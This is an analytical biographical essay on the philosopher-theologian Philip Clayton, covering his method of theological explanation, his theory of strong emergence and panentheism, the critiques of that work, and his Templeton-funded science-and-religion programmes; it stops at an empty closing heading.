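# Philip Clayton: his career from Munich and Yale to Claremont, and his theology of emergence

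## Training in Munich and Yale, and theology as explanation

Philip Clayton (born 1956) is an American philosopher and theologian. From 2003 until he retired, he held the Ingraham chair at Claremont School of Theology (CST), a Methodist-related graduate school in California. He is known mainly for defending strong emergence, the view that complex wholes such as minds have causal powers of their own, and panentheism, the doctrine that the world is in God but God is more than the world. He also ran science-and-religion programmes with money from the John Templeton Foundation, and in 2015 he co-founded an institute to promote what he calls ecological civilization. He first worked on method, asking whether a religious belief can explain anything in a sense that a physicist would recognise.

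The dates below, except the last, come from Clayton's curriculum vitae. The last is an inference from Claremont School of Theology's *CST Announces Dr. Philip Clayton's Retirement*, which gives his time in the chair as more than 20 years.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1978 | BA, Westmont College |
| 1980 | MA, Fuller Theological Seminary |
| 1981–83 | Study at the University of Munich on a German scholarship |
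| 1984, 1985, 1986 | MA, MPhil and PhD, Yale (doctorate joint in philosophy and religious studies) |
| Spring 1986 | Visiting assistant professor, Haverford College |
| 1986 to 1990 or 1991 | Assistant professor of philosophy, Williams College |
| 1990–91 | Fulbright fellow, Munich |
| 1991–2003 | Sonoma State University |
| 1994–95 | Humboldt professor, Munich |
| 2001–02 | Guest professor, Harvard Divinity School |
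| 2003 | Ingraham Professor, CST |
| 2006–07 | Visiting posts at Cambridge and Harvard |
| 2011–13 | Dean at CST; provost, later executive vice president, of Claremont Lincoln University |
| 2023 or later | Retirement from CST |

Clayton dates the end of his time at Williams to 1990 in his short list of appointments and to 1991 in the detailed one. He spent 1990–91 in Munich, so he may have stopped teaching in 1990 and kept the post for a year on leave, but that is a guess.

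### Munich before Yale

Clayton began his Yale doctorate in Germany. While still at Fuller, he had met the Munich theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg (1928–2014) on a visit to Claremont and asked to start doctoral work under him. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) paid for two years in Germany. Clayton (2014) recalls in *Wolfhart Pannenberg (1928-2014)* that he wrote the first 200 pages of the dissertation there and always regarded Pannenberg as its "true mentor", although Yale awarded the degree. The thesis, *Explanation From Physics to the Philosophy of Religion* (1986), compares explanation in the natural sciences, the social sciences and religious reflection, and looks for the formal features they share. It is plainly the first version of the book he published three years later, while at Williams.

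Clayton kept up his connection with Pannenberg and Munich. He and Carl Braaten edited *The Theology of Wolfhart Pannenberg: Twelve American Critiques* (1988), and he translated Pannenberg's *Metaphysics and the Idea of God* (1990). He also spent two more years in Munich on Fulbright and Humboldt awards.

In 1931 the philosopher and mathematician Heinrich Scholz set out minimum conditions for any science: its statements must not contradict one another, must concern a single field of objects, and must be possible to check. Karl Barth, the dominant Protestant theologian of the period, accepted the first condition only with reservations and rejected the others outright. Pannenberg (1972), in *The Nature of a Theological Statement*, sided with Scholz against Barth. He argued that a statement is a sentence that can be true or false, and that it serves as a hypothesis until someone settles which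 it is. A sentence that nobody could check even in principle is therefore not a statement. He applied this to creeds too, because "I believe in God the Father" expresses a commitment that has no object if there is no God.

Nobody can observe God directly, so Pannenberg proposes to test the consequences of belief in God. If "God" means the reality that determines everything, then no finite thing can be fully understood without reference to God, and belief in God ought to deepen our understanding of the world. To the extent that it does, the belief gains support. Pannenberg recognizes that this test can't yet cover "everything", because history is still going on. He therefore turns to the history of religions, where believers keep finding out whether their inherited gods help them make sense of new experience. Neither strict verification nor Karl Popper's test of falsification by a single counter-example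 applies to such beliefs. Pannenberg expects them to be corroborated only provisionally until the kingdom of God comes, when final verification will be possible.

This test is loose, because Pannenberg does not say what would count as failing it, short of a whole religion losing its hold on people. *Seminar on Foundations*, a paper on his method, raises a different worry. It accepts the demand for public criticism but holds that religious insight comes with commitment, so commitment also plays some part in the judging.

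Asked what he learned, Clayton names *Gründlichkeit*, or rigorousness, but he seems to owe Pannenberg more than that. Pannenberg had already described explanation as supplying a new frame of reference in which something puzzling becomes intelligible, and had refused to let theologians use faith to protect their claims from testing. Clayton adopted both ideas and looked for a philosophy of science that could make the testing less vague.

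### The argument of the 1989 book

*Explanation from Physics to Theology* moves from physics through the social sciences and philosophy to religion, asking what an explanation is in each. According to Larson's summary in *Thoughts on "Explanation from Physics to Theology"* (2025), the general answer is that an explanation tells us why things are as they are or happen as they do. Clayton thinks every discipline shares "intersubjective criticizability", meaning that other people, including outsiders, must be able to criticise the answer.

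Clayton finds two camps on explanation in the natural sciences. Formalists such as Carl Hempel treat an explanation as a deduction of the event from general laws and a description of the starting conditions. Contextualists, of whom Thomas Kuhn is the best known, reply that what scientists count as data already depends on their paradigm, the framework of theories and values that their community shares. Clayton sides with Imre Lakatos, who tried to keep Kuhn's attention to the history of science without giving up rational standards. Lakatos's unit of analysis is the research programme, which has a core of assumptions that its members shield from refutation and a surrounding belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when problems arise. A programme progresses while the revisions account for new facts and degenerates when they merely rescue the core.

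Clayton draws from this a three-step routine of finding a problem, proposing a hypothesis and testing it publicly over time. He also concludes that if scientists can establish that a theory fits reality only by showing that statements fit with one another, nobody can posit "a fundamental difference in kind between empirical and nonempirical disciplines", and the rest of the book depends on this conclusion.

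Social scientists have an extra task, because the people they study have already interpreted their own lives. Robert Russell, founder of the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley, highlights this "double hermeneutic" in Counterbalance's *Further Developments in Methodology*. Followers of Wilhelm Dilthey had concluded that the human sciences should aim at understanding, meaning entering into another's experience, and leave explanation to physicists. Clayton treats understanding as a precondition for explanation. An anthropologist has to understand a culture from the inside before explaining it, but work that stops at understanding, however rational, is not yet science.

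Clayton discusses truth twice in the chapter on philosophy. He first holds that a philosophical explanation is true if it is coherent in the widest sense, and that also requiring correspondence with the world adds nothing. Later he separates the definition of truth from the criterion for it, so that correspondence may be part of what "true" means even though we can check only coherence. Larson prefers the second version, rightly, because the first makes it hard to exclude a perfectly consistent fairy tale. Some of the coherence theory may come from Lorenz Puntel, with whom Clayton also studied in Munich and whose work on truth he later cites.

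In *Explanation From Physics to Theology*, Clayton (1989) distinguishes three kinds of religious explanation. A private explanation satisfies one believer, a communal one satisfies a congregation or church, and an intersubjective one addresses anybody willing to consider it. Clayton insists that theologians must work with all three. He also argues that theologians, unlike scholars of religion, may not describe and explain a rite while setting aside the question of its truth. He reaches this conclusion by defending the doubting or "secular" believer, for whom the truth of the tradition is an open question.

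Clayton acknowledges that much does not carry over from physics to theology. Claims become harder to test empirically as one moves toward theology, so coherence has to count for more, and questions of meaning become more important. Theologians, unlike chemists, also answer to a religious community. When they enter another field, they have to argue by its standards. A theologian who rejects a finding in psychology, for example, has to make the case on psychological grounds.

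### One claim worked through

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Clayton (1997) describes a procedure that one could follow. One accepts whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. He treats this kind of inference as an account of single explanations within the broader theory of research programmes. One of his examples is the claim that God set the physical constants so that intelligent beings would evolve.

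The first step is to fix the question as a contrast. "Why are there human beings?" is too vague. "Why do the constants have values that permit life, and not other values?" will do. Next the theist states the hypothesis: a creator intended such beings and chose the constants accordingly. The third step brings in the plausible rivals, and here the claim runs into difficulty. Had the constants been different, nobody would be here to measure them, so our existence already guarantees that we find life-permitting values. Clayton thinks this makes the need for a designer less clear. (It is a thin sort of explanation, one might answer. It tells us why we observe no other values, and leaves open why a universe with observers exists.)

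The last step compares the remaining hypotheses by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, coherence, precision, an identifiable mechanism and the power to unify. Theism does well on unification, since it can place results from several sciences within one account of God's purposes, but it does badly on mechanism. Clayton admits that divine agency resembles no ordinary cause and is hard to identify or check. He expects support to be spread across several hypotheses, with no proof for either side. In Lakatos's terms, the existence of a creator would sit in the hard core and the claim about the constants in the protective belt, where a theologian could give it up without abandoning theism. A long series of such retreats that added nothing to our understanding would be a sign of degeneration.

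Clayton considers a more exact method and rejects it. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* on evidence *e* and background assumptions *k*:

$$P(h \mid e,k) = P(h \mid k)\,\frac{P(e \mid h,k)}{P(e \mid k)}$$

Suppose *h* is the theory that all life shares a common ancestry. A naturalist needs the theory and so starts with a high value for *P(h | k)*. A theist who expects God to intervene in history starts with a low one, and Clayton regards both as rational. They disagree about the background knowledge *k*, so the formula cannot settle the dispute. He is probably right, but the same disagreement arises at his own third step, which requires deciding which rivals are plausible enough to list. He concedes that no neutral observer could make the list for everyone, but the step does at least make each side show its list.

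Clayton uses the method to criticize a fellow Christian, the law professor Phillip Johnson, who had attacked Darwinism by collecting its difficulties. Clayton replies that until Johnson offers a better explanation of the same data, biologists need not give up theirs. He also wants theological proposals to overlap causally with the scientific theories they mention. Pannenberg asked for less. In a 2001 interview with Oord in *Future Perfect*, he hoped for "consonance" between theology and science and added that theology works on its own methodological level.

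### The main objection

J. Wesley Robbins, a pragmatist philosopher at Indiana University South Bend, thought the whole project misconceived. In a review of *Explanation from Physics to Theology* for *Zygon*, Robbins (1992) charges Clayton with "a half-hearted holism". Holism is the view that our beliefs are tested against the world together, rather than resting on a privileged class of observation sentences. Clayton needs holism to soften the line between physics and theology, but Robbins argues that he then draws another line, between disciplines that really explain and literary ones that only offer "construals". The explanatory disciplines differ in being guided by the belief that the ideally coherent explanation would also correspond to reality.

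Robbins argues that if the world were steering theologians toward one coherent account, their views should be converging. Physicists have become better at prediction and control over centuries, whereas Judaism, Catholicism and Protestantism have each kept splitting into conflicting forms. He concludes that whether to class theology with physics or with literature is a moral question about what sort of culture we want.

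Clayton can answer the charge of inconsistency with his own distinction between the criterion of truth and its definition. One can hold that coherence is our only test of truth and still mean by "true" that things are as we say they are. Wentzel van Huyssteen, whose book Robbins reviewed alongside Clayton's, made the related point in *Van Huyssteen Response to Robbins* that one can be a holist for reasons other than pragmatist ones. The argument from proliferation is much harder to answer. A defender could reply that theologians have discarded some options, as Clayton suggested in 1997 about the idea of a God who continually breaks natural laws, but growing aware of difficulties is weak progress compared with that of physics. By then Clayton himself was writing that theologians could claim equal standing with scientists only once they had tested their proposals in a scientific spirit and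 had results to show.

### The dispute with Nancey Murphy

Nancey Murphy, a philosopher at Fuller, published her own Lakatosian account, *Theology in the Age of Scientific Reasoning*, in 1990. She and Clayton agreed on so much that he later wrote of a "Lakatos/Clayton/Murphy theory". Their first difference was over prediction. Lakatos credited a programme for predicting novel facts. Murphy kept that requirement but changed the definition, counting a fact as novel if it played no part in constructing the theory and someone first documented it, or its relevance, afterwards. Her data came from communal discernment, the practice by which a church judges whether an experience is from God.

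Clayton reviewed Murphy's book in the *CTNS Bulletin* in winter 1991, in an exchange Counterbalance records, and Murphy reviewed *Explanation from Physics to Theology* in *Faith and Philosophy* the following year. They disagreed over prediction. In a 1992 review of a book by Michael Banner, Clayton complains that neither Banner nor Murphy seems interested in making Lakatos "less empiricist". Murphy's position is more demanding than Clayton's. Making Lakatos less empiricist would spare theologians a test they may be unable to pass, but it would also remove the feature that made Lakatos attractive, a fairly strict way of telling progress from decline.

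By the end of the decade the argument had moved to truth. Murphy had adopted Alasdair MacIntyre's view that standards of rationality belong to particular traditions. Clayton (1999), in *Shaping the Field of Theology and Science*, objects that to believe something is to believe it really true, and that our limited evidence does not change what "true" means. He also thinks she has made science and theology "separate but equal", with each protected from outside criticism by its own criteria. His March 1997 article in *Zygon* had already rejected both separating scientific theories from religious ones and identifying the two. He adds that Murphy herself uses public evidence, despite her position. With the cosmologist George Ellis, she had argued that the fine-tuning of the physical constants supports theism, because no rival explanation of it belonged to a research programme with earlier successes.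 Clayton finds this too confident, and points out that Buddhists have sophisticated arguments too.

In *Theology and Science within a Lakatosian Program*, Murphy (1999) denies that she has dispensed with truth. She had once compared a system of beliefs to a crossword, in which answers must fit the clues (correspondence) and each other (coherence). She says it is harder to judge between whole conceptual schemes, and she thinks Clayton has missed MacIntyre's main achievement, which was to explain how one tradition can sometimes prove rationally superior to another. On the word "equal", she grants that theology's data are much more questionable than those of the hard sciences.

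That concession removes most of the second complaint. Clayton's objection to Murphy's hierarchy of sciences, which puts theology at the top, is also awkward because, by Larson's account, his own book arranges the disciplines in much the same order. Clayton and Murphy still disagree about whether people in different traditions can assess each other's explanations directly. Clayton thinks they often share enough standards to do so, while Murphy expects them to need a long comparison of the traditions' histories first.

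Clayton and Murphy also argued about whether theologians should call human beings purely physical. Clayton argued in a 1999 article that a universe containing genuinely spiritual properties is therefore more than physical. Murphy replied that this was a dispute over words, because she too held that persons have spiritual properties that make a difference in the world.

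## Emergence and panentheism, the core of his theology

Clayton bases his argument that people are more than physical on a theory of emergence, which he sketched in a 1999 essay on neuroscience and worked out in *Mind and Emergence* (2004). In the essay he looked for a position between dualism, which treats the mind as a separate substance, and the denial that mental states exist. According to Counterbalance's *Neuroscience, the Person, and God*, he thought that either extreme would block serious discussion between neuroscientists and theologians, because dualism puts the mind permanently beyond scientific study and denying mental states leaves theologians with nothing to discuss.

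### Strong and weak emergence

In *Emergence Everywhere?!* (2006), the theologian Antje Jackelén quotes the book's definition of emergence as "the theory that cosmic evolution repeatedly includes unpredictable, irreducible, and novel appearances". The definition covers all of natural history, and minds are only one case. Leach's 2008 profile, *Emergence and Transcendence in Philip Clayton*, reports that Clayton cites the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, who counted 28 levels of emergence since the Big Bang. Clayton holds that everything is made of one basic kind of stuff, but he denies that the entities physicists list are all that exists.

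In a 2003 article, *Emergence, Supervenience, and Personal Knowledge*, Clayton credits Michael Polanyi with keeping the theory of emergence alive between the British emergentists of the 1920s and the revival of the 1990s. The British emergentists disagreed about how much emergent things can do, and Clayton counts C. D. Broad as a strong emergentist and Samuel Alexander as a weak one.

Suppose a woman at a meeting decides to vote for a motion and raises her arm. Everyone agrees that cells in her brain fire and muscles contract, but people disagree about her decision.

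| View | What the decision is | What makes the arm go up |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism | Activity in her neurons, under another name | The neurons |
| Weak emergence | A pattern in that activity, which we need to mention to make sense of her vote | The neurons |
| Strong emergence | A property of the whole person, which no neuron has | The neurons and the decision, which affects how the neurons behave |
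| Soul-body dualism | An act of a non-physical soul | The soul, acting on the brain |

Weak emergentists and reductive physicalists therefore agree about the cause but describe it differently. Clayton's view requires downward causation, which he defines as a "non-additive causal influence" of a whole on its parts. In his view, the woman's decision adds something beyond the sum of what her neurons do separately, though she has no soul that could decide without them.

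Clayton rejects dualism because neuroscientists keep finding correlations between brain states and states of consciousness, though he admits that these correlations do not strictly disprove dualism. He argues against physicalism by appealing to the experience of acting. For instance, he notices that he has decided to rewrite a sentence and that the sentence then changes.

Clayton (2006) refined the scheme in *Emergence from Physics to Theology* by separating claims about knowledge from claims about what exists. Our failure to reduce biology to physics may come from the limits of present theories, or nature may have features that nobody could ever know. Organisms may be no more than fairly stable structures, or they may be "fully as real as quarks and muons". He takes the stronger option in both cases.

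### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019) produced the best-known argument against this position. Applied to the vote, it consists of five claims that cannot all be true:

1. The woman's decision caused her arm to rise.
2. The decision is not identical with any physical event in her brain.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical. It means that some chain of neural events was enough by itself to raise the arm.
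4. An event with a sufficient cause has no second, separate cause, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets kill a man at the same instant.
5. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined in that way.

The last three claims imply that only physical events caused the arm to rise. Either the decision was one of those events, which contradicts the second claim, or it did nothing, which contradicts the first. The problem remains even if decisions cause only further thoughts. If every thought depends on a brain state, a decision can produce a new thought only by producing the brain state on which that thought depends.

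Clayton keeps the first two claims and in effect rejects the third. In his *Zygon* reply he grants that physics is necessary for explaining mental life but denies that it is sufficient, because the explanation must also include mental causes and the person as an agent in a social world. He adds that physicalists usually defend closure by appealing to the conservation of energy. This supports closure less than it seems to, since conservation fixes the total amount of energy but not what directs it. But if the decision makes a neuron fire that would otherwise have stayed quiet, the ordinary electrical and chemical laws give the wrong prediction for that neuron. That error should be detectable, and Clayton does not point to one in his reply.

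Clayton relies more on the explanations we use. Nobody could explain the vote by listing neurons and leaving out the motion, the meeting and the woman's reasons. But a weak emergentist can accept this, because what we need to explain an event may differ from what causes it.

Clayton also argues that epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states exist but do nothing, "makes no evolutionary sense". Presumably he means that natural selection would not have built up so elaborate a capacity if it were useless. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks that decisions are distinct from brain events and have no effects. It does not work against a physicalist who identifies the decision with a brain event, because that event did raise the arm and selection could favour it.

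Clayton avoids Kim's argument by rejecting causal closure. His position is consistent, and someone who is more certain of her own agency than of closure can reasonably share it. But he does not refute the argument, because he gives no independent reason to reject closure, and a physicalist will say that he has assumed what he needed to show.

### The *Zygon* symposium

*Zygon* published four responses to *Mind and Emergence* in September 2006, with Clayton's reply. James Haag, then a doctoral student in Berkeley, came closest to raising Kim's problem. In *Between Physicalism and Mentalism* (2006), Haag objects that treating mental causation as basic begs the question, and that Clayton never explains how a mind that nobody could construct from physical processes gets its causal power.

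Haag prefers the theory of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, which builds up from physics in three stages. The first covers properties that only large numbers of molecules have together, such as the surface tension of water. At the second stage, a system's existing form affects how it develops. Two snow crystals at the same temperature and humidity can grow differently because they already have different shapes, which limit where new ice can attach. At the third, a system passes on something of its form to a successor, as living things do. Haag sees no reason why this account could not be extended as far as minds.

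Clayton answers that Haag wants two incompatible things. Haag agrees that a person's reasons are real causes, but the more physical he makes the theory, the harder it is to keep reasons as causes. This is a good reply, because the crystal's shape is an arrangement of molecules, so Kim seems to have no reason to object to it and it doesn't seem to help Clayton. Clayton also thinks that Deacon needs more stages. He and the biologist Stuart Kauffman had listed five conditions for a minimal agent, which probably only living things such as single cells meet. Clayton adds a further level for beings who act on a conception of themselves. None of this explains where the extra causal power comes from, so Haag's question remains open.

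They also disagreed about supervenience, the principle that there is no mental difference without a physical one. Clayton accepts only a weak version, in which brain states and mental states go together in our world but need not do so in every possible world. Critics find this too weak to count as dependence, since it implies that the woman at the meeting could have an exact physical copy with no mind. Haag advises Clayton to drop the term and rely on emergence, which brings in evolutionary history. Clayton keeps it as part of the account, as a reminder that thought depends on the brain at each moment. He gives the example that if he had a stroke while writing a sentence, the sentence would be worse.

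Jackelén wondered whether emergence was a fad that theologians were taking up just as physicists dropped it. She also disliked the picture of nature as a ladder with God at the top, and feared that people would use it to justify social hierarchies. Clayton replies that "hierarchy" means only that complexity has increased over time, and that no scientist, speaking as a scientist, can call complex things more valuable. This answers her worry about social hierarchies, but he does not address her objection that emergence seems to work from the bottom up, so that downward causation looks like an addition from outside.

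### From mind to God in the Boyle Lecture

Clayton extended the theory to religion in the 2006 Boyle Lecture at St Mary-le-Bow in London. Richard Bentley had opened the original series in 1692 with a refutation of atheism. Clayton was less ambitious, as his title suggests. A revised text appears as "The Emergence of Spirit: From Complexity to Anthropology to Theology?" in *Science and Religion in the Twenty-First Century* (Re Manning and Byrne, 2013).

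A chapter with a very similar title in his book *Adventures in the Spirit* (2008) covers the same three subjects. Natural scientists describe a world in which complexity grows and minds appear. Anthropologists find that human beings construct meaning in everything they do. Drawing on the sociologist Peter Berger, Clayton treats religion as the attempt to see the entire universe as humanly significant. In his account, the universe has acquired spiritual properties through these meaning-making creatures and has, in a sense, become aware of itself.

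Samuel Alexander roughly equated those properties with God in his Gifford Lectures of 1916–18, where deity is a quality toward which the universe is evolving. Clayton thinks this connects nature and God too directly. A Patheos review of his book *Adventures in the Spirit* quotes his warning against "any straight-line extrapolation" from emergence in science to a theory of deity. He holds instead that God is not less than personal, and for anything more specific he turns to religious experience and existing religious traditions.

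Clayton admits that emergence stops being a scientific argument at this point. "Emergence by itself does not prove God," he writes in a note to his *Zygon* reply. Niels Henrik Gregersen, the Danish theologian who responded to the lecture, agreed. In *Emergence in Theological Perspective* (2006), he says that emergentists refute thoroughgoing reductionism, but that someone can accept strong emergence without believing in God. Deacon and the biologist Ursula Goodenough, for example, use emergence to argue that nature needs no theistic explanation.

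Clayton argues only that theism is permissible. *Emergence and the Spirit* (2009), another review, quotes a long passage in which he says that science constrains beliefs about divine action without ruling out a Creator, and that it is dogmatic to call personal agency and meaning "foreign to this universe". An atheist can agree with the last point, because human agents are part of the universe. In 1997 Clayton had required theologians to compare their hypothesis with its rivals. The argument from emergence does not yet meet that standard, because it removes an obstacle to theism without making that comparison. Gregersen goes slightly further and suggests that theism best accounts for the general trend toward complex creatures, at least for people who want an explanation of reality as a whole.

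### What kind of panentheism

Clayton's God is personal and created the world, yet contains it. This separates Clayton from pantheists, who identify God with the world, and from classical theists, who hold that God sustains a distinct world that makes no difference to God. Thomas Aquinas held that the relation between God and creatures is real in the creatures but exists in God only in our way of thinking. Clayton wants the relation to be real in God too.

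Clayton takes much of this from A. N. Whitehead, whose followers developed process theology. Whitehead described reality as events that are partly constituted by their relations to one another, and he thought that God is in the world as truly as the world is in God. In his view, God influences each event by a "lure", an attraction toward better possibilities, but cannot compel it. Clayton adopts the lure and the two-way relation between God and the world. But he assumes that God could override physical processes and chooses not to. He also leaves room for God to have created the world freely, whereas many process theologians think that God must always have some world. He calls the result "kenotic trinitarian panentheism", where "kenotic" comes from the Greek word for self-emptying.

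Steven Crain, another of the *Zygon* critics, saw no need to leave classical theism. He argued that the Creator can be intimately present to everything if God is neither identical with the world nor a separate thing alongside it. Clayton objected that these two denials do not explain how God is present. Whitehead's theory of relations is at least an attempt to explain it. However, the "in" of the panentheist claim that the world is in God is also a metaphor, and panentheists need to explain it without simply repeating that God and the world are close.

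The comparison with mind and body raises a more serious problem. Clayton has repeatedly endorsed the model of the world as God's body, but in his own theory minds emerge from bodies and depend on them. If God is related to the world in the same way, God is a late product of the world and cannot have created it. If the relation is different, the comparison no longer explains how God could act in the world.

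Clayton responds by limiting how far the theory of emergence applies to God. He calls his position "moderately emergent theism" and holds that God's existence does not depend on the universe. The reviewer for Patheos finds it awkward that someone who rejects dualism in human beings brings back something like it for God, and suggests that God may always have had some universe as a body. Clayton made a similar objection to Crain, who had written that God acts in the world "as if" emergent from it. Clayton said that if the two cases are not analogous, the conclusion does not follow. By the same reasoning, Clayton can still use the mind to illustrate how God might be present in the world, but it gives him little support for the claim that God acts there.

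### "Not even once"

Clayton developed his account of divine action with Steven Knapp, a literary scholar and university president. They defended it in *The Predicament of Belief* (2011), but Clayton had already made the core argument in *Zygon*, in reply to van Huyssteen's complaint that theologians should not let science limit where God can act.

Clayton and Knapp argue that if God once diverted a falling boulder away from a group of hikers, God would be responsible for failing to divert the rocks that hit other hikers, and for every avalanche and tsunami that kills innocent people. God plainly does not prevent these deaths, and could not do so consistently without destroying the regularity that finite agents need to develop and learn to act. They conclude that a God who wants such agents to evolve may not coerce any purely physical or chemical system, "not even once".

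The principle still permits God to influence minds. People weigh many influences before they act, so a divine lure need not determine what they do or break any law of nature. Whether God can lure simpler organisms depends on how far they resemble agents. Such influence requires strong emergence. If a thought is nothing more than chemistry, God cannot affect it without altering a chemical system, and Clayton accepts that his theological use of emergence would then be pointless.

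One can question the step from "once" to "always". Constant rescues would make nature unpredictable, but one rescue in a thousand years hardly would. God could therefore prevent only the very worst disasters. Clayton and Knapp can answer that any such limit would be arbitrary and that victims of disasters just below it would have reason to complain. This is plausible, but people often accept an arbitrary limit when the alternative is no protection.

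The exception for minds raises a harder case. If the boulder has come loose and the hikers are walking toward the place where it will land, God could save them without touching the rock, by giving one of them a strong inclination to stop and look up. Clayton allows influence of that kind, so the original question returns. If God ever prompts anyone in this way, why not these hikers, and everyone else in danger? A defender could say that the lure is always present and people often miss it, or that it draws them toward good ends in general and doesn't warn them of specific dangers. Either answer protects God from the charge of favouritism. The second does so by making divine influence too vague to help anyone in particular, and a critic could reply to the first that a loving God would make the lure harder to miss.

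The principle also rules out miracles in which God overrides physical processes, including any bodily resurrection that would require this. Clayton calls this loss "a hard cost" for traditional theists. In *Mind and Emergence* he had discussed a subtler possibility in which God determines the outcome of individual quantum events without changing the overall probabilities. The later principle seems to exclude that too, at least where the events belong to purely physical systems.

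### Computing and technology

Clayton has also addressed computing and technology. He published "Computers and the Spirit" in 1997, his programme Science and the Spiritual Quest held a conference on computing, and he gave a keynote in Arizona on technology and human nature in 2005. His curriculum vitae lists a grant programme across the California State University called "Ethics and Values in the Information Age", dated 1995 in one place and 1997 in another. He later appeared on a podcast for Christians interested in using technology to transform human life. The topics listed in the episode notes, the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Philip Clayton & The Spectrum of Belief*, include "technophobes" and "technophiles", Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and the choice between a precautionary and a "proactionary" approach to new technology. It is unclear from the notes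 which approach Clayton favoured.

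## Templeton-funded programmes and university leadership

Clayton developed much of his theology at Sonoma State University, a public university north of San Francisco. He arrived in 1991, became a full professor in 1993, and later chaired the philosophy department and directed an Office for Academic Innovation. Clayton says he left in 2003, but *Prof Philip Clayton*, a profile for the International Society for Science and Religion, gives 2001. He spent 2001–02 at Harvard and then led a project at Stanford, so he may have stopped teaching at Sonoma two years before he gave up the post. While at Sonoma, he began running programmes for the John Templeton Foundation, which the investor John Templeton set up in 1987, partly to encourage research connecting science and religion.

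### Science and the Spiritual Quest

The largest programme Clayton led was Science and the Spiritual Quest (SSQ), which Robert Russell's Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley ran from 1996 to 2003. Clayton's curriculum vitae gives its budget as $5 million and dates his leadership from 1997 in one list and from 1999 in another. The later date is right, because the theologian and Episcopal priest W. Mark Richardson, who conceived the project, directed its first phase, which ended with a conference in Berkeley in 1998, according to CTNS's *Science and the Spiritual Quest Investigators*. Clayton was principal investigator of the second, international phase, from 1999 to 2003.

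The organisers began with the scientists' work and left doctrine for later. They invited physicists to meet other physicists, and geneticists to meet evolutionary biologists, in private workshops for people of different religions. The main question was how the practice of science was itself a spiritual experience. Participants then spoke at public conferences. The organisers expected that people who shared a research field would trust one another enough to talk about God. William Phillips, a Nobel laureate in physics, recalled that "our common bond as physicists easily bridged our differences" of religion. Clayton said that such exchanges might also help humanity to avoid a "clash of civilizations".

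SSQ differed from apologetics, in which a believer defends the truth of one religion. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences states that SSQ advocated no particular religious or scientific position, and it counts agnosticism and atheism among the outlooks represented. SSQ also differed from the academic study of religion. Its organisers chose people who were willing to talk and let them speak for themselves, whereas a sociologist studying scientists' beliefs would draw a sample that included those with no interest in the subject.

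They therefore collected testimony, or what Clayton in 1989 had called private explanations. A workshop can prepare people to compare such explanations with rival ones, but a Muslim astrophysicist and a Quaker computer scientist can each describe a harmony between faith and research without learning whether either faith is true.

The workshops involved 122 scientists, including the primatologists Jane Goodall and Frans de Waal, the cosmologist Andrei Linde, and Charles Townes, who shared the Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser. Harold Morowitz, Terrence Deacon and Ursula Goodenough, whose ideas figure in the debate about Clayton's theory of emergence, also took part.

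SSQ held 17 public events in nine countries, including conferences at Harvard, at UNESCO in Paris, and in Granada, Tokyo and Bangalore. In the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences' *History*, the organisers estimate a total attendance of 11,535, but nearly 7,000 of those people seem to have come to a single event in Bangalore with Goodall and the physicist Roger Penrose. The organisers also claim to have reached more than 400 million people through the media, but their own list gives 378 million "media impressions". Each impression is one chance to see a report, so the same person can be counted many times. According to Counterbalance's *Philip Clayton*, the 1998 conference alone produced nearly 100 million impressions and put SSQ on the cover of *Newsweek*.

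At the Bangalore conference of January 2003, scientists from different religions met as scientists but evidently disagreed about what the meeting was for. Townes listed parallels between science and religion. The Indian respondents accepted his list but said that their own traditions brought the two even closer than Western theism allows. Other speakers pointed to hunger, illiteracy and unsafe water, and argued that discussions of science and religion matter only if they change how people act. In the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences' *Science and Beyond*, the organisers concede that the meeting revealed "the myopia of many Western discussions".

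John Wilson, a Christian critic of this search for common ground, attended the opening of the Harvard conference in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of September 11. In *Science and the Spiritual Quest* (Books & Culture, 2001), he welcomed the return of religion to such a setting. But many of the speakers seemed to him to want a universal outlook that took the best from every tradition and left out its distinctive claims. A couple of them treated the attacks as evidence of where religious certainty leads. Wilson wondered what place this left for people who believe a catechism.

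The programme produced several books. Richardson and the science writer Gordy Slack published twelve interviews as *Faith in Science* (2001). Clayton was one of four editors of *Science and the Spiritual Quest* (2002). Its subtitle describes the contents as "new essays", but Publishers Weekly's *Science and the Spiritual Quest* points out that they are really interviews and talks from an early meeting. They range from the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler on the justice of a God who allows genetic disease to the philosopher Michael Ruse on whether Darwinism and atheism belong together. Clayton and three of the Indian organisers of the Bangalore conference edited *Science and Beyond* (2004), which shares the conference's main title. With Jim Schaal, SSQ's programme director, Clayton then edited *Practicing Science, Living Faith* (2007). Its twelve interviewees include Thomas Odhiambo, a Kenyan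 entomologist who drew on both Christian and African animist traditions in his work on sustainable farming. According to the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences' *SSQ Publications*, some of the twelve find a deep harmony between faith and science, while others still struggle with the tensions.

### Clayton's other Templeton work

SSQ was one of several connections between Clayton and the foundation. The sums in this table come from his curriculum vitae.

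| Years | Award or role | Programme budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Grant from the CTNS Science and Religion Course Program | |
| 1997–2004 | Member of the foundation's board of advisors, with administrative duties | |
| 1998 | Templeton award for best book in religion and science | |
| 1999 | First annual Templeton research prize | |
| 1999–2003 | Principal investigator, SSQ | $5 million |
| 2002–03 | Principal investigator, Stanford Emergence Project | |
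| 2003–06 | Senior advisor, Global Perspectives on Science and Spirituality | $3 million |
| Undated | Administrator or senior advisor, Science and Religion Course Program | $13 million |
| Undated | Board member of the foundation | |

The course programme paid university teachers to create new courses on science and religion. The John Templeton Foundation counts 336 grants of $10,000 between 1998 and 2002, a total of $3.36 million. This is about a quarter of Clayton's figure, so the rest presumably went on workshops, administration or other phases of the programme. The 1999 "prize" was a research grant. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences gives its full name, which specified work on "the Constructive Interaction of the Sciences and Religion".

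### Does the money favour harmony?

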